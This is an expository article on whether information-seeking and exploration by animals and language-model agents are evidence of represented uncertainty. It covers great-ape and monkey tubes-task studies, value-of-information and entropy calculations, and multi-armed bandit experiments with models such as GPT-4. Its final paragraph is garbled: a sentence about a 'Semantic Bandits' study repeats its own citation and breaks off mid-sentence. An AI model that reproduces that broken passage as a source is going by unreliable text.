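# Exploration and information-seeking by language-model agents as evidence of represented uncertainty

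## What would it mean for an agent that seeks information to represent uncertainty?

Information-seeking is any action an agent takes to learn something, such as looking, searching, asking or testing. Exploration is closely related and means choosing an option that looks worse or less familiar than another in order to learn about it. Psychologists study both because an agent that looks only when it lacks an answer seems to keep some track of what it lacks. *Chimpanzees show some evidence of selectively acquiring information by using tools* recounts one such test, from which a large literature on animals grew. Apes and children who had not seen where food was hidden looked into the hiding places before choosing one. AI systems built on language models now also run searches, ask their users questions and try unfamiliar options. Inferring an inner state from this behaviour is harder to justify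 for these systems than for animals, because they learned from text in which people look things up and ask questions when one would expect them to.

A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It becomes an agent when software around it carries out what it writes. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as large language models "autonomously using tools in a loop", and Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, describes the loop formally. The agent has a goal, such as buying a shirt. At each step it receives an observation, such as the text of a web page. From the goal, the observation and the history of earlier steps, it generates some reasoning and an action, whose result comes back as the next observation. All of this text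 makes up the context, which the model reads each time it produces more. The model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, normally don't change during a task, so what the agent finds out can affect its later choices only through the context. The question is whether anything in the model, between reading the context and choosing an action, represents several possibilities and how likely each one is.

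### Uncertainty about the world, about oneself and about the next word

When a prize is in one of two boxes, an observer who is uncertain about the world treats both boxes as possible and gives each a weight, perhaps 70% for the left and 30% for the right. Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2022) point out in *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* that this uncertainty is part of the observer's belief, not a feature of the world, since the prize is in one box or the other. The weights depend on what the observer has seen and on the assumptions used to infer the prize's location from that evidence.

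Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, distinguish the thought that the left-hand line is longer, which is about lines, from the thought "I am uncertain whether the left-hand line is longer", which is about the thinker. The second thought is an example of metacognition, which Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, define as the capacity to monitor, assess and regulate one's own cognitive processes. Researchers on language models use the word loosely. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, survey the field and find no agreed definition. Some papers use the word for an evaluation of competence from internal states, while others use it for little more than a model revising its first answer.

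An agent can be uncertain about an outcome without being uncertain about its odds. Someone about to toss a coin she knows to be fair can hardly be less certain of the result, but she has no doubt about the odds. Matsnev gives a practical case in which a single confidence figure hides the source of the doubt. A shopping agent may report low confidence because many similar products fit the request, or because a request such as "find me a shirt" leaves out the size and colour. Caution is appropriate in the first case, while in the second it makes more sense to ask the user.

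*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) argues that the spread of a language model's next-token probabilities should not be read as the model's uncertainty about the world, even though these probabilities form a proper distribution and are often easy to obtain. Its example is a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. A model that imitates written reports of coin tosses should give "heads" whatever share it has in those reports. A model whose training rewards the likeliest answer should put all its probability on "heads", since any probability on "tails" lowers its expected score. If the user wants the odds, the model should print "70%" as text. Each of these outputs is correct for its task, but only the printed figure is meant as an estimate of how often the coin lands heads.

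Token probabilities can be a poor guide to how uncertain an outcome is. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat to flip a coin ten times each. Both models answered "heads" every time, with a token probability of about 1.0, and both rolled a 4 on every throw of a die. Yet in conversation they stated the correct odds for such scenarios. Token probabilities can also be spread out for reasons unrelated to the facts. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gives the example of a model that splits its probability evenly between "the" and "a", a choice that usually doesn't change what is being claimed. Wagner and Abend note that a model that favours heads may also divide its probability between "heads" and "the coin landed on heads", which are two wordings of the same answer.

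Token probabilities still have some value as evidence. Steyvers and Peters report that they tend to separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones better than the model's stated confidence does. A model could print "70%" because such figures are common in sentences of that sort, so the printed figure is not a direct reading of an inner state either. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) lists it as a separate channel from both the token probabilities and the probability that the evidence warrants.

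### Four explanations of one look

Now suppose the agent lifts a lid and looks inside before it chooses a box. At least four things could be behind this.

Information-seeking may be a fixed habit. *Metacognition in dogs* summarises an argument by the psychologist Josep Call, who considered a "search, locate, retrieve routine" as a rival explanation for his own apes' behaviour, in which the animal searches until it finds the food, without monitoring what it knows. Searching for information the animal already has would reveal such a routine. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a study of an Arctic fox, predicts that an animal without metacognition will either choose at random or seek information even after watching the food being hidden. A language-model agent that searches the web before every answer, even for arithmetic, has this kind of habit.

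Alternatively, the agent might respond to a cue that was present in the past when looking was worthwhile. The cue might be a screen in front of the boxes when the prize is hidden, for an animal, or the word "latest" in a question, for a language model. This agent looks selectively, and in a simple test it will seem to know when it is ignorant. It goes wrong when the cue doesn't match the evidence. For instance, if the screen was up but the animal heard the prize rattle into the left box, it would still look before choosing.

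An agent with a graded state that tracks the evidence would behave differently again. As evidence for one box mounted, the agent would give that box more weight and become less inclined to look. It would also weigh looking against other things it cares about, a trade-off that Call named the passport effect. People check again for a passport more readily than for a tram ticket, and more readily if they packed it yesterday than five minutes ago. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques*, describe the same balance in general terms, weighing the need for information against the drawbacks of getting it and the risk of going without.

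Finally, the look may come from a thought about the agent's own ignorance, such as "I do not know where it is". Common sense explains people's searches this way, but Carruthers and Williams think this explanation is wrong for monkeys and largely wrong for people too. On their account, a search springs from an emotion-like state whose content is a question, such as whether the food is in A or in B. This state arises when the animal fails to come up with information it needs, and it drives the search until the animal finds an answer. The animal is thus sensitive to its ignorance without representing it. Proust (2019) opposes this account and is willing to attribute "procedural" metacognition to some animals.

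The dispute is hard to settle by watching where an agent looks. *Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys* suggests that a search aimed at the specific missing fact points to awareness of that gap. But an animal with a question about A and B will look at A and B without needing to think about itself. Carruthers and Williams propose a stronger test, in which people seek information while judging their own confidence in an unrelated task. If seeking information draws on self-assessment, the confidence judgments should disrupt the search more than an equally difficult second task would. They predict no difference. The outcome matters less for represented uncertainty than it may seem, since an agent can assign weights to two possibilities without thinking about itself.

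### When a look is worth its price

Suppose one of two boxes holds a prize worth 10 points, and an agent can give up 1 point to look and find out which. An agent that looks always ends up with 9 points. An agent that doesn't look takes the likelier box, and if that box has probability *p* of holding the prize, the agent gets 10*p* points on average. At even odds that is 5 points, so looking is better by 4. If *p* is 95%, the average is 9.5 points, so looking is worse by half a point.

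The switch from looking to choosing blind comes where 10*p* = 9, at 90%. More generally, a look that fully reveals which of two boxes holds the prize is worth paying for when *V*(1 − *p*) > *c*, where *V* is the prize, *c* is the price of looking, and *p* is the probability that a blind choice would be right. The left-hand side is the value of the information, which is the chance that a blind choice would be wrong times the prize that would be lost. Doubling the prize moves the switch up to 95%, and raising the price to 3 instead moves it down to 70%.

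| What lies behind the look | Agent watched the prize go in | Even odds, look costs 1 | 95% for one box, look costs 1 | Even odds, look costs 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed habit | Looks | Looks | Looks | Looks |
| Cue: "I did not see it go in" | Does not look | Looks | Looks | Looks |
| Graded state that tracks the evidence | Does not look | Looks | Does not look | Does not look |
| Thought about its own ignorance, with a sense of how deep it is | Does not look | Looks | Does not look | Does not look |

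An agent whose information-seeking varies with the probability in this way must be sensitive to that probability. It need not stop at exactly 90%. A risk-averse agent will keep seeking information at 92%, and one that chooses with some randomness will taper off instead of stopping abruptly. The agent only needs to seek less information as the probability rises, with everything else held constant.

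A language-model agent may produce the whole pattern by following a cue in its text. If the context gives the odds as "95%", a rule such as "do not look if the number is above 90" is enough. To guard against this, experimenters can vary the value of the prize and the price of looking, and present the evidence in different forms: a tally of where the prize was before, a witness who is usually right, or a brief glimpse. Walker and colleagues collect the criteria that neuroscientists apply to the same problem in brains. Activity that represents uncertainty should change when the uncertainty changes (sensitivity), even when the experimenter holds a confounding feature fixed, such as the contrast of an image (specificity). It should stay the same when only irrelevant features vary (invariance), and it should affect behaviour (functionality). They add that, in practice, each criterion is a matter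 of degree.

Represented uncertainty, in this sense, is an internal state that varies with the evidence for the open possibilities and guides action because it varies in this way. An agent with a learned routine, by contrast, has been trained to seek information always, or whenever a certain cue appears, whatever the evidence. The state could be a single variable for how uncertain the agent is, or a set of weights on the possibilities, with the uncertainty implicit in how the weights are spread. Walker and colleagues regard it as an open question which of the two observers use. Philosophical theories disagree about whether such a state amounts to a belief or a credence.

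### How much a question tells

With two boxes and one possible look, the only decision is whether to look. Usually an agent must also decide what to look at, and for that it helps to measure uncertainty itself. The standard measure is entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

The sum runs over the possibilities, and the result is in bits. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy and a fair die has 2.58. Two boxes with probabilities of 90% and 10% have about 0.47. Entropy doesn't depend on what the possibilities are, so an even split between "the" and "a" also has 1 bit. Nor does it depend on how different they are. Walker and colleagues observe that a belief divided between two orientations of a line has the same entropy whether the orientations are nearly parallel or far apart.

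Expected information gain is the average reduction in entropy that a question or test will bring. Eight equally likely answers have an entropy of 3 bits. A yes-or-no question that splits them 4 and 4 always leaves four candidates, or 2 bits, so it gains 1 bit. A question that splits them 1 and 7 identifies the answer one time in eight and otherwise leaves seven candidates, or log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits. The average remaining entropy is 7/8 × 2.81 ≈ 2.46 bits, so the expected gain is about 0.54 bits. Halving the candidates each time finds the answer in three questions, while naming them one at a time takes 4.4 on average. An agent that reliably picks the even split, however the candidates are worded, is behaving as if it kept track of which ones are still possible.

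An outcome can be unpredictable without being informative. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) considers a learner who knows that a coin either always lands heads or always lands tails. If the two hypotheses are equally likely, the learner's odds for the next toss are 50–50, just as they would be for a coin known to be fair. But tossing this coin once reveals which hypothesis is true, a gain of one bit, whereas the learner would gain no information about the fair coin by tossing it. Theorists disagree about how much uncertainty from lack of knowledge this learner has. Those who measure it by how much the remaining hypotheses disagree call it maximal, while those who count the remaining hypotheses call it close to zero. The measure based on disagreement is the useful one for predicting whether an agent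 should toss the coin, because here it equals the expected information gain. Whether an agent can reduce its uncertainty also depends on the actions available to it. Kirchhof and colleagues note that the ambiguity of a user's request looks irreducible until the agent has the option of asking about it.

An observation can also give an agent information without raising its expected payoff. Suppose that looking at the two boxes gives only a glimpse, which indicates the correct box 80% of the time and still takes 1 point off the payoff. At even odds the glimpse is worthwhile, because following it brings an expected 8 − 1 = 7 points, against 5 for a blind choice. An agent already 85% sure of the left-hand box would also learn something from the glimpse, about 0.15 bits. But even if the glimpse indicated the right-hand box, the left-hand box would still be the better bet, at 59%. The agent would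 choose the left-hand box whatever it saw, so it would lose a point without improving its choice.

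## Why are animals that look before choosing credited with tracking what they do not know?

Experimenters cannot tell an animal that the left-hand box has a 95% chance of holding food, so they have to change what it knows by changing what it sees. In 2001, two psychologists found a simple way to do this, now called the tubes task. An experimenter puts food into one of two hollow tubes lying on a platform with their ends facing the animal. On some trials the animal watches, and on others a screen blocks its view. The animal can then bend down and look through the tubes before touching one, and it gets the food only if it touches the right one. Marsh (2019), in *The Information-Seeking Paradigm*, explains that because looking takes effort and delays the meal, an animal that is aware of what it knows should look only when it has not seen the food go in.

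The first six animals, three chimpanzees and three orangutans, looked more often when they had not seen the food being hidden. On those trials they found the food 83% of the time when they looked and 45% of the time when they did not, which is about the rate expected from guessing. Eleven chimpanzees then faced three tubes, and twelve children aged about two and a half played the same game for stickers. Both groups looked more when the screen had blocked their view. But three of the chimpanzees never looked on those trials, and the others often kept looking after their first look had shown them the food.

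With two tubes, when the first tube an ape checked was empty, it chose the other without looking on 27% of trials, and five of the six apes did this at least once. This was rarer with three tubes. Chimpanzees that had found two of them empty chose the third without looking 14% of the time, and children did so 5% of the time. These choices matter for the later argument because an animal that only wants to see food has no reason to stop looking before it sees some.

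### Ways to look without being uncertain

Several mechanisms could explain the difference between the two kinds of trial without the animal being aware of its own ignorance. One is a form of cue-following in which the animal reaches for a place where it has just seen food and otherwise looks first by default.

Another possible explanation is generalized search, a routine in which the animal explores until it sees food. Marsh reports a related suggestion from psychologist Josef Perner that the sight of food is pleasant in itself. The animal would then be looking for pleasure and pick up the information by accident.

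The psychologist Robert Hampton proposed a subtler explanation, called response competition. An animal can't reach for a tube and peer into it at the same time. A fresh memory of food going into the left-hand tube produces a strong urge to reach, which keeps the animal from looking. Without that memory the urge is weak, and the animal is freer to do other things, including peering. On this account the animal never decides to find anything out. It does have an internal state that varies by degree, though, since the urge presumably grows with the strength of the memory and the looking depends on the urge. The account doesn't involve the animal weighing the benefit of looking against the effort, or the value of the food against the risk of losing it.

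### Changing the price, the delay and the prize

Josep Call, who had helped devise the tubes task, varied these things in *Do apes know that they could be wrong?* (2010). In part of his first experiment, which involved 16 gorillas, chimpanzees and bonobos, he set the tubes at an angle so that an ape had to lean sideways and strain to see in. This made the apes look much less often when they had watched the hiding. The chimpanzees' median rate of looking fell from 58% of trials to 25%, but only from 100% to 92% when they had not watched. A default of looking regardless of effort would not produce this pattern, but response competition might, since a weak urge to look is easier to discourage than a strong one.

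The same experiment also tested whether the apes were responding to what they could infer about the food's location or only to the screen blocking their view. After hiding the food behind the screen, the experimenter sometimes shook each tube in turn, and the food rattled in one of them. Seven of the 16 apes had shown in an earlier study that they could find food by its sound. Those seven looked less often after the rattle than after a silent hiding, while the other nine looked about equally often in both cases. An animal that searches until it sees food should ignore the noise. The result is only suggestive, because it rests on seven animals and a one-tailed test.

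Call next let 24 apes watch food go into a tube, then made them wait 5, 20, 60 or 120 seconds before choosing. On half of the trials, wooden blocks covered the ends of the tubes, so the apes' choices showed how much they had forgotten. On the other half, they could look inside first. As the delay grew, accuracy fell and looking rose, almost exactly in step across the four delays. A rule based on whether they had seen the food go in cannot explain this, since they had seen it every time. Yet even after two minutes, their first look went to the correct tube more often than chance. They still had some memory of where the food was and looked anyway, as an agent would if it were perhaps 80% sure of the remembered tube instead of 100%.

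In the last experiment, Call varied the food. Twenty-one apes looked more often before choosing when the food was a grape than when it was a piece of orange or carrot, even if they had watched the experimenter hide it. They remembered the location about equally well in both cases, since their first look was about equally accurate. An agent that multiplies its chance of error by what it stands to lose would behave this way. Of all the results, this one fits response competition worst, because a better prize should strengthen the urge to reach and so make the apes look less often.

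Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, report that macaques also fail to show the pattern that response competition implies. But they leave open the possibility that competition produces most of the looking and the pleasure of seeing a grape adds a few extra looks. Call's reply to the pleasure account is that an ape seeking pleasure would look equally often whether or not it had watched the food being hidden. That is a good answer to the pleasure account alone, but it doesn't rule out the two mechanisms working together.

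### When the missing fact is not where the food is

Response competition is a less plausible explanation when the animal needs to know something other than the food's location. In *Language-Trained Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Name What They Have Seen* (Beran, Smith and Perdue, 2013), three chimpanzees had to name a hidden food to get it. They could name it at once or visit the container first. In two experiments they were more likely to go and look when they could not know the contents, and more likely to name the food straight away when they had seen it. *Chimpanzees show some evidence of selectively acquiring information by using tools* argues that response competition has no role here, because the chimpanzees named the food at a distance and did not reach towards it. A determined critic could still say that when no name comes to mind, the tendency to name is weak, so the chimpanzee walks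 to the container instead.

In *Information seeking about tool properties in great apes* (2017), Bohn and colleagues had chimpanzees and orangutans choose a tool to reach food. Sometimes the apes saw the tools before a barrier went up, and sometimes they had to peek over the barrier to find the one they needed. They peeked more when they had not seen the tools beforehand. Foraging habits and the pleasure of seeing food explain this poorly, since the apes already knew where the food was.

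The chimpanzee tool study also separated seeing food from needing information. Three chimpanzees, Lana, Sherman and Mercury, faced five lidded containers and could use a length of pipe to lift the lids. At first the experimenters handed them the pipe, and the chimpanzees often lifted a lid that they had just seen lifted. They became more selective once taking the pipe meant giving up an immediate choice. When the pipe was in the next enclosure, none of them fetched it after seeing where the food was, but they fetched it on 75% to 95% of the trials in which they had seen only an empty container.

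Then the experimenters hid two foods, a grape and a marshmallow. All three chimpanzees preferred the marshmallow. An animal that searches until it sees food should stop at the grape. When only a grape was hidden and they saw it, the chimpanzees mostly pointed to it. When they saw the grape but knew that a marshmallow was also hidden, all three took the pipe more often, and the difference was statistically significant for two of them. But they were not consistent, and Lana took the pipe on only about half of the trials that called for it.

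The animals did less well when they had to infer where the food was. When the experimenters showed that four of the five containers were empty, only Sherman usually pointed straight to the fifth. The other two kept fetching the pipe, probably because they followed a rule of fetching it whenever they had seen no food, according to the study. So one animal may search flexibly on a task where another follows a simple rule.

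All three chimpanzees had practised before their searching became selective, so learned associations might explain it. Alexandra Rosati and Laurie Santos avoided this problem in *Spontaneous Metacognition in Rhesus Monkeys* (2016) by giving each of 120 free-ranging monkeys a single trial. Two tubes formed a V, and a monkey could check both through a gap where they met. According to Scientific American's *Monkeys Can Think about Thinking, Too*, 27 of the 30 monkeys that had not seen the food being hidden went to the gap first, compared with 13 of the 30 that had.

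An undecided monkey might drift towards the middle without wanting to look at anything. To test this, Rosati and Santos gave the other 60 monkeys one straight tube. It had no opening at the centre, so going there would reveal nothing, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Do Monkeys Know When They Don’t Know Something?* Fewer than a third of these monkeys went to the centre, which makes indecision alone an unlikely explanation. It is less clear why 13 informed monkeys went to the gap. They may have been checking a memory, or they may simply have found the gap attractive.

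Chimpanzees also look again when they have already seen a lot but the evidence conflicts. Subias and colleagues describe an experiment by O'Madagain and others in which apes chose the larger of two visible rewards. The boxes then turned, and lenses made the other reward look larger. Chimpanzees and five-year-old children peeked in from the top before making a final choice, while three-year-olds did not. A rule of looking only when one has seen nothing can't explain this. When a partner contradicted them by pointing to the other box, the children checked again but the chimpanzees did not, so not every kind of contrary evidence prompts chimpanzees to look.

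### Animals that do poorly

Among the animals that do poorly on these tests, capuchin monkeys are the best studied. Subias and colleagues describe capuchins that looked into transparent tubes when they had no need to, and into bent tubes that could never show them the food. When looking took more effort, capuchins looked less whether or not they had seen the food being hidden, whereas apes and macaques mainly cut out unnecessary looks. Hampton (2019) notes that capuchins are much less likely than rhesus monkeys to behave metacognitively in the same situations, and suggests that some primates may lack the ability.

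*Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys* shows more precisely what goes wrong. Nine capuchins chose among three cups, each with an upper and a lower compartment. Only one cup had food in both compartments. A monkey could check the upper compartments by standing up and the lower ones by crouching and looking through a clear stand. The experimenters varied which compartments they filled while the monkeys watched.

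The monkeys peeked more when the cups were opaque than when they were transparent, but where they peeked didn't match what they had missed. Peeks that would have supplied the missing fact led to the right cup 58% of the time, against 48% for other peeks, a difference too small to be reliable. A further experiment with 16 monkeys, who sometimes needed to know which cup had no lid, had similar results. The study's interpretation is that capuchins notice that they lack information without knowing which information they lack. The task itself may explain some of the failure, because even with everything in plain view the monkeys chose the best cup on only 61% of trials in one experiment and 68% in the other.

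Lemurs have done worse still. The one study Subias and colleagues found, which covered three species, gave no evidence that the animals adjusted their looking to what they had seen. The lemurs may not have understood that they could see food through a transparent tube, and looking may have taken too little effort to be worth avoiding.

Monkeys also tend to look when they could have worked out the answer. Marsh notes that lion-tailed macaques and capuchins can find food by elimination when they have to, but look anyway if they get the chance. Only great apes, and only some of them, have used such inferences instead of looking. Marsh asks whether monkeys know only what they have seen, while apes also know what they have inferred. The explanation may be simpler, since looking takes little effort in these tasks, an inference can go wrong, and macaques have usually faced more hiding places than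 apes.

### Uncertain about the tubes, or about oneself?

Peter Carruthers can accept nearly all of these results because he thinks uncertainty about the food is enough to drive the search. He and David Williams apply the same reasoning to opt-out tests, in which an animal may decline a problem. Call describes an experiment by Hampton in which rhesus monkeys saw an image, waited, and then chose between a memory test with a good reward and a poorer reward without a test. They were more accurate on tests they had chosen to take than on tests they had to take, and one monkey declined more often after longer delays. Hampton concluded that the monkeys knew when they had forgotten. Carruthers and Williams think a monkey need only assess the risk of taking the test, and an animal that looks into a tube need only feel curious or anxious. Researchers have since adapted opt-out tests to language models.

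Call concedes that anxiety could explain why his apes looked more after a delay or when the food was a grape. He replies that it can't explain why they looked less when looking was harder, since the difficulty should not change their anxiety. This reply is weak, because an anxious animal can still weigh relief against effort. Call also argues that even an anxious ape would have to assess the state of its information. But an ape that is 80% confident that the food is in the left-hand tube, and prefers grapes to carrots, would behave the same way by thinking only about tubes and food. His results therefore don't establish that the apes knew they could be wrong.

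Brain studies give the metacognitive reading better support. Subias and colleagues describe experiments in which temporarily shutting down parts of a monkey's frontal cortex impaired its bets on its own memory but left the memory intact. In another study, changing the contrast of images altered monkeys' confidence without altering their accuracy. Confidence in these tasks seems to depend on more than the strength of the memory. Still, the monkeys were judging answers rather than deciding whether to look. Perner's distinction between being in a state and knowing that one is in it also applies here, because having a separate confidence signal does not amount to having a thought about oneself.

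Carruthers and his opponents both credit the animal with a state that reflects how far it has settled where the food is. But the animal might instead look by default, as part of a generalized search, or because it enjoys seeing food. These explanations are a more serious challenge to represented uncertainty than Carruthers's account, because none of them requires such a state.

### Five behavioural tests

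The animal experiments suggest five tests for any agent that can look, search or ask. Each rules out a different simple explanation.

| Test | What the agent must do | What passing shows | What passing leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | Seek information only when uninformed | The search is not a fixed habit | The agent may follow a cue, such as the screen |
| Cost sensitivity | Seek less as the price rises, above all when the information matters little | The price affects the decision to search | The agent may have a weak urge that any effort discourages |
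| Grading | Seek more as the evidence weakens | The search depends on something that has degrees | The agent may follow a graded cue, such as the time since the hiding |
| Targeting | Look where the missing fact is | The search depends on which fact is missing | The agent may have learned where to look in each situation, and need not think about its own ignorance |
| Transfer | Seek information appropriately in a new situation without training | The agent does not depend on training in that particular task | An older habit may cover the new situation |

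Graded looking does not by itself show that an ape is consulting its memory, because the ape could be following a rule of looking after a long wait. Marsh describes an experiment that avoids this problem. Rhesus monkeys had to classify a picture hidden behind blocks, which they could remove one by one. In one version, a single block covered everything they needed to see, and the monkeys kept going until it was gone, however many others they had to remove. When they stopped therefore depended on what they had seen rather than on how many blocks they had removed.

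Where an animal searches is the best evidence of the form its uncertainty takes. A single internal level of uncertainty could make an agent search more or less, but it could not direct the search to a particular place. The capuchins' behaviour fits such a single level. Marsh also describes baboons that could ask for another view of either of two images, one harder to identify than the other. They tended to choose the harder one, and this requires some record of which image they were less sure about.

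Whether the test shows transfer to a new situation depends on what counts as new. A free-ranging macaque may never have seen two tubes in a V, but it has probably looked into many gaps in search of food. Even if it looks into the tubes out of habit, it may still represent its own uncertainty. The test does rule out learning from rewards in the experiment.

The tests are stronger in combination because each has a different simple explanation. A rule about waiting times doesn't predict extra looks for a grape, nor does a taste for grapes predict fewer looks after a rattle. Call's apes showed selectivity, cost sensitivity and grading, but over dozens of trials in a task that soon became familiar. The rhesus monkeys at the V-shaped tubes showed selectivity, targeting and transfer. They could not show cost sensitivity or grading, because each monkey had only one trial and neither the effort of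 looking nor the delay varied.

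## Do language models try uncertain options because they are uncertain?

Often the only way to learn about an option is to choose it and accept the result. A diner who wonders whether a new restaurant is better than her usual one has to eat there to find out. Researchers study this kind of choice with the multi-armed bandit, a game named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). An agent has a fixed number of turns, and on each turn it picks one of several machines, called arms. Each arm has its own average payout, which the agent doesn't know, and the agent sees only what the chosen arm pays.

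The game is easy to put into text. A program describes the arms, lists the earlier choices and payouts, and prompts the model to choose the next arm. Much of the evidence on whether language models explore without special training comes from games like this.

Researchers usually score the agent by its regret, which is the reward it loses by not choosing the best arm every time:

*R* = Σ (*μ*\* − *μ*ₐ)

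Here *μ*\* is the average payout of the best arm, *μ*ₐ is that of the arm the agent chose, and the sum runs over the turns. If the best arm pays 1 point 60% of the time and another pays 1 point 40% of the time, each choice of the worse arm adds 0.2 to the regret. An agent that starts out not knowing the payouts should expect some regret, because it has to try the worse arms to learn that they are worse.

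### Three ways to choose an arm

A greedy agent always chooses the arm with the best average so far. If arm A has succeeded in 8 of 10 tries and arm B in 1 of 2, the agent chooses A, at 80% against 50%, and ignores how little it knows about B. This can make it miss the best arm. Suppose one of five arms succeeds 60% of the time and the others 40%, and a greedy agent starts by trying each once. If the best arm fails on that trial and any other arm succeeds, the agent never returns to the best arm, because its average stays at zero while the other arm's average stays above zero. This happens in about 35% of games.

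UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm, adds a bonus for arms that the agent has rarely tried. The letters stand for "upper confidence bound", and the score of each arm is

mean + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

where *t* is the number of turns so far and *n* is the number of times the agent has chosen that arm. After 12 turns, A's bonus is √(2 ln 12 / 10) ≈ 0.70 and its score is about 1.50. B's bonus is √(2 ln 12 / 2) ≈ 1.58 and its score is about 2.08, so UCB1 picks B. (The scores can exceed 1, although the payouts can't, because the bonus is generous.) If B then fails twice, its score drops to 1.40 while A's creeps up to 1.53, and the algorithm goes back to A.

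Thompson sampling uses random draws instead of a bonus. The agent keeps a probability distribution over each arm's true payout rate, draws one value at random from each distribution, and chooses the arm with the higher draw. If it starts by treating every payout rate as equally likely, it now estimates 75% for A and, with much less certainty, 50% for B. It draws a higher value for B, and so tries B, about 18% of the time. As results accumulate, the distributions narrow, and the agent chooses B less often if B really is worse.

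| Rule | Arm A (paid 8 of 10) | Arm B (paid 1 of 2) | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.80 | 0.50 | A |
| UCB1 | 1.50 | 2.08 | B |
| Thompson sampling | Higher draw 82% of the time | Higher draw 18% of the time | Usually A |

A language model that picks B might be doing something like UCB1, but a single choice isn't enough to establish that. The model might instead be alternating between arms, picking at random or avoiding the letter A.

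### Directed exploration and noise

Psychologists had to answer the same question about people. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) describes directed exploration as deliberately favouring the more informative options, and random exploration as choosing more noisily. In the Horizon Task, a bandit game, people do more of both when they have many choices left than when they have few. That makes sense, since information is more useful when there are more choices left to apply it to, and has no use on the last turn.

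The psychologist Samuel Gershman devised a regression that separates the two kinds of exploration in a game with two arms. It predicts the probability of choosing arm 1:

*P*(arm 1) = Φ(*w*₁*V* + *w*₂*RU* + *w*₃*V*/*TU*)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution function, which turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. *V* is the estimated value of arm 1 minus that of arm 2. If *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ are the standard deviations of those two estimates, the relative uncertainty *RU* is *σ*₁ − *σ*₂ and the total uncertainty *TU* is √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²). The researcher computes these quantities from what the player has seen and finds the weights that best fit the player's choices.

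A positive *w*₂ indicates directed exploration, because the player favours an arm for being more uncertain. A positive *w*₃ indicates that the player chooses more randomly when total uncertainty is high, as Thompson sampling does, without favouring the more uncertain arm. In the worked case, with A as arm 1, *V* is 0.25, *RU* is about −0.10 and *TU* is about 0.25. A player with *w*₃ = 1 and the other weights at zero chooses A about 84% of the time, close to the exact Thompson figure of 82%. If *w*₂ is raised to 5, the share falls to 68%, because the other arm is more uncertain.

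A positive *w*₂ is better evidence than a single choice, but a language model could produce one without responding to uncertainty. In most bandits, the arm with the less certain value is also the arm with fewer tries, so a player who follows a rule of picking the less-tried arm will look like a directed explorer. Conversely, a player who tends to repeat earlier choices will seem to dislike uncertainty, even if uncertainty plays no part in the decisions.

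The rule about counts is less useful in a changing bandit, where the payout rates drift, because an arm that the agent tried 20 times long ago may now be the uncertain one. Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared people with language models on changing and unchanging bandits, using choice models to separate the strategies. Models that reason at length before answering showed about as much directed exploration as people in a simple, unchanging task, but not in a changing one. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) similarly reports, in its review of earlier work, that these models became more human-like in simple settings but still struggled with directed exploration in more complex ones. We would expect this if the models were relying on counts. But a changing task also requires keeping track of more information, and the models may have failed to do so.

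Another difficulty is that a choice in a bandit serves both to earn a reward and to provide information. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) separate these purposes in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, using a task in which samples earn no reward.

### Why GPT-4 abandoned the best arm

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early study, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now several generations old. The main game had five arms, one of which paid 60% of the time and the others 40%. In the basic version, the prompt listed every past choice and its result, and GPT-4 had to name an arm without explaining its choice. In more than 60% of the 500-turn runs, it tried the best arm only a few times and then never chose it again.

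Krishnamurthy and colleagues then varied the prompt. They presented the arms as buttons or as advertisements, hinted at the need to balance exploration against exploitation, summarised the history, asked for a distribution over arms, and let the model reason step by step. Only one combination worked. GPT-4 explored well, and earned about as much as Thompson sampling, when it received the hint, reasoned step by step and saw a summary with the number of tries and the average payout of each arm. The same prompt failed without the summary. In some of the failing setups, the model, unlike a greedy agent, kept choosing the arms almost equally often until the end and never settled on one.

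The summary contained the two numbers that UCB1 needs. GPT-4 may have used them to judge how uncertain each arm was, or it may have followed a simple rule about small counts. Either way, the experimenters had already turned a long history into a measure of how little the agent knew.

The failures without a summary may partly come from trouble calculating averages from a long list, since an agent that can't do this will choose badly even if it tries to explore. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested this skill separately. They gave models a history with equally many results for each of five arms and asked for the arm with the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did poorly, and they did worse as the history grew longer and the gap between arms smaller. Harris and Slivkins regard this as a partial explanation of the 2024 failures.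 GPT-5-mini got every case right, which suggests that newer models no longer face this obstacle. But finding the highest average is only the greedy step, so a perfect score does not show that a model explores.

The form of the history can still make a difference. *Semantic Bandits*, a 2026 study by Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*

Qwen3-32B played a ten-turn game with three fields to plant. It tried two of the fields on average when the prompt listed every result, but all three when the prompt gave counts and averages instead.

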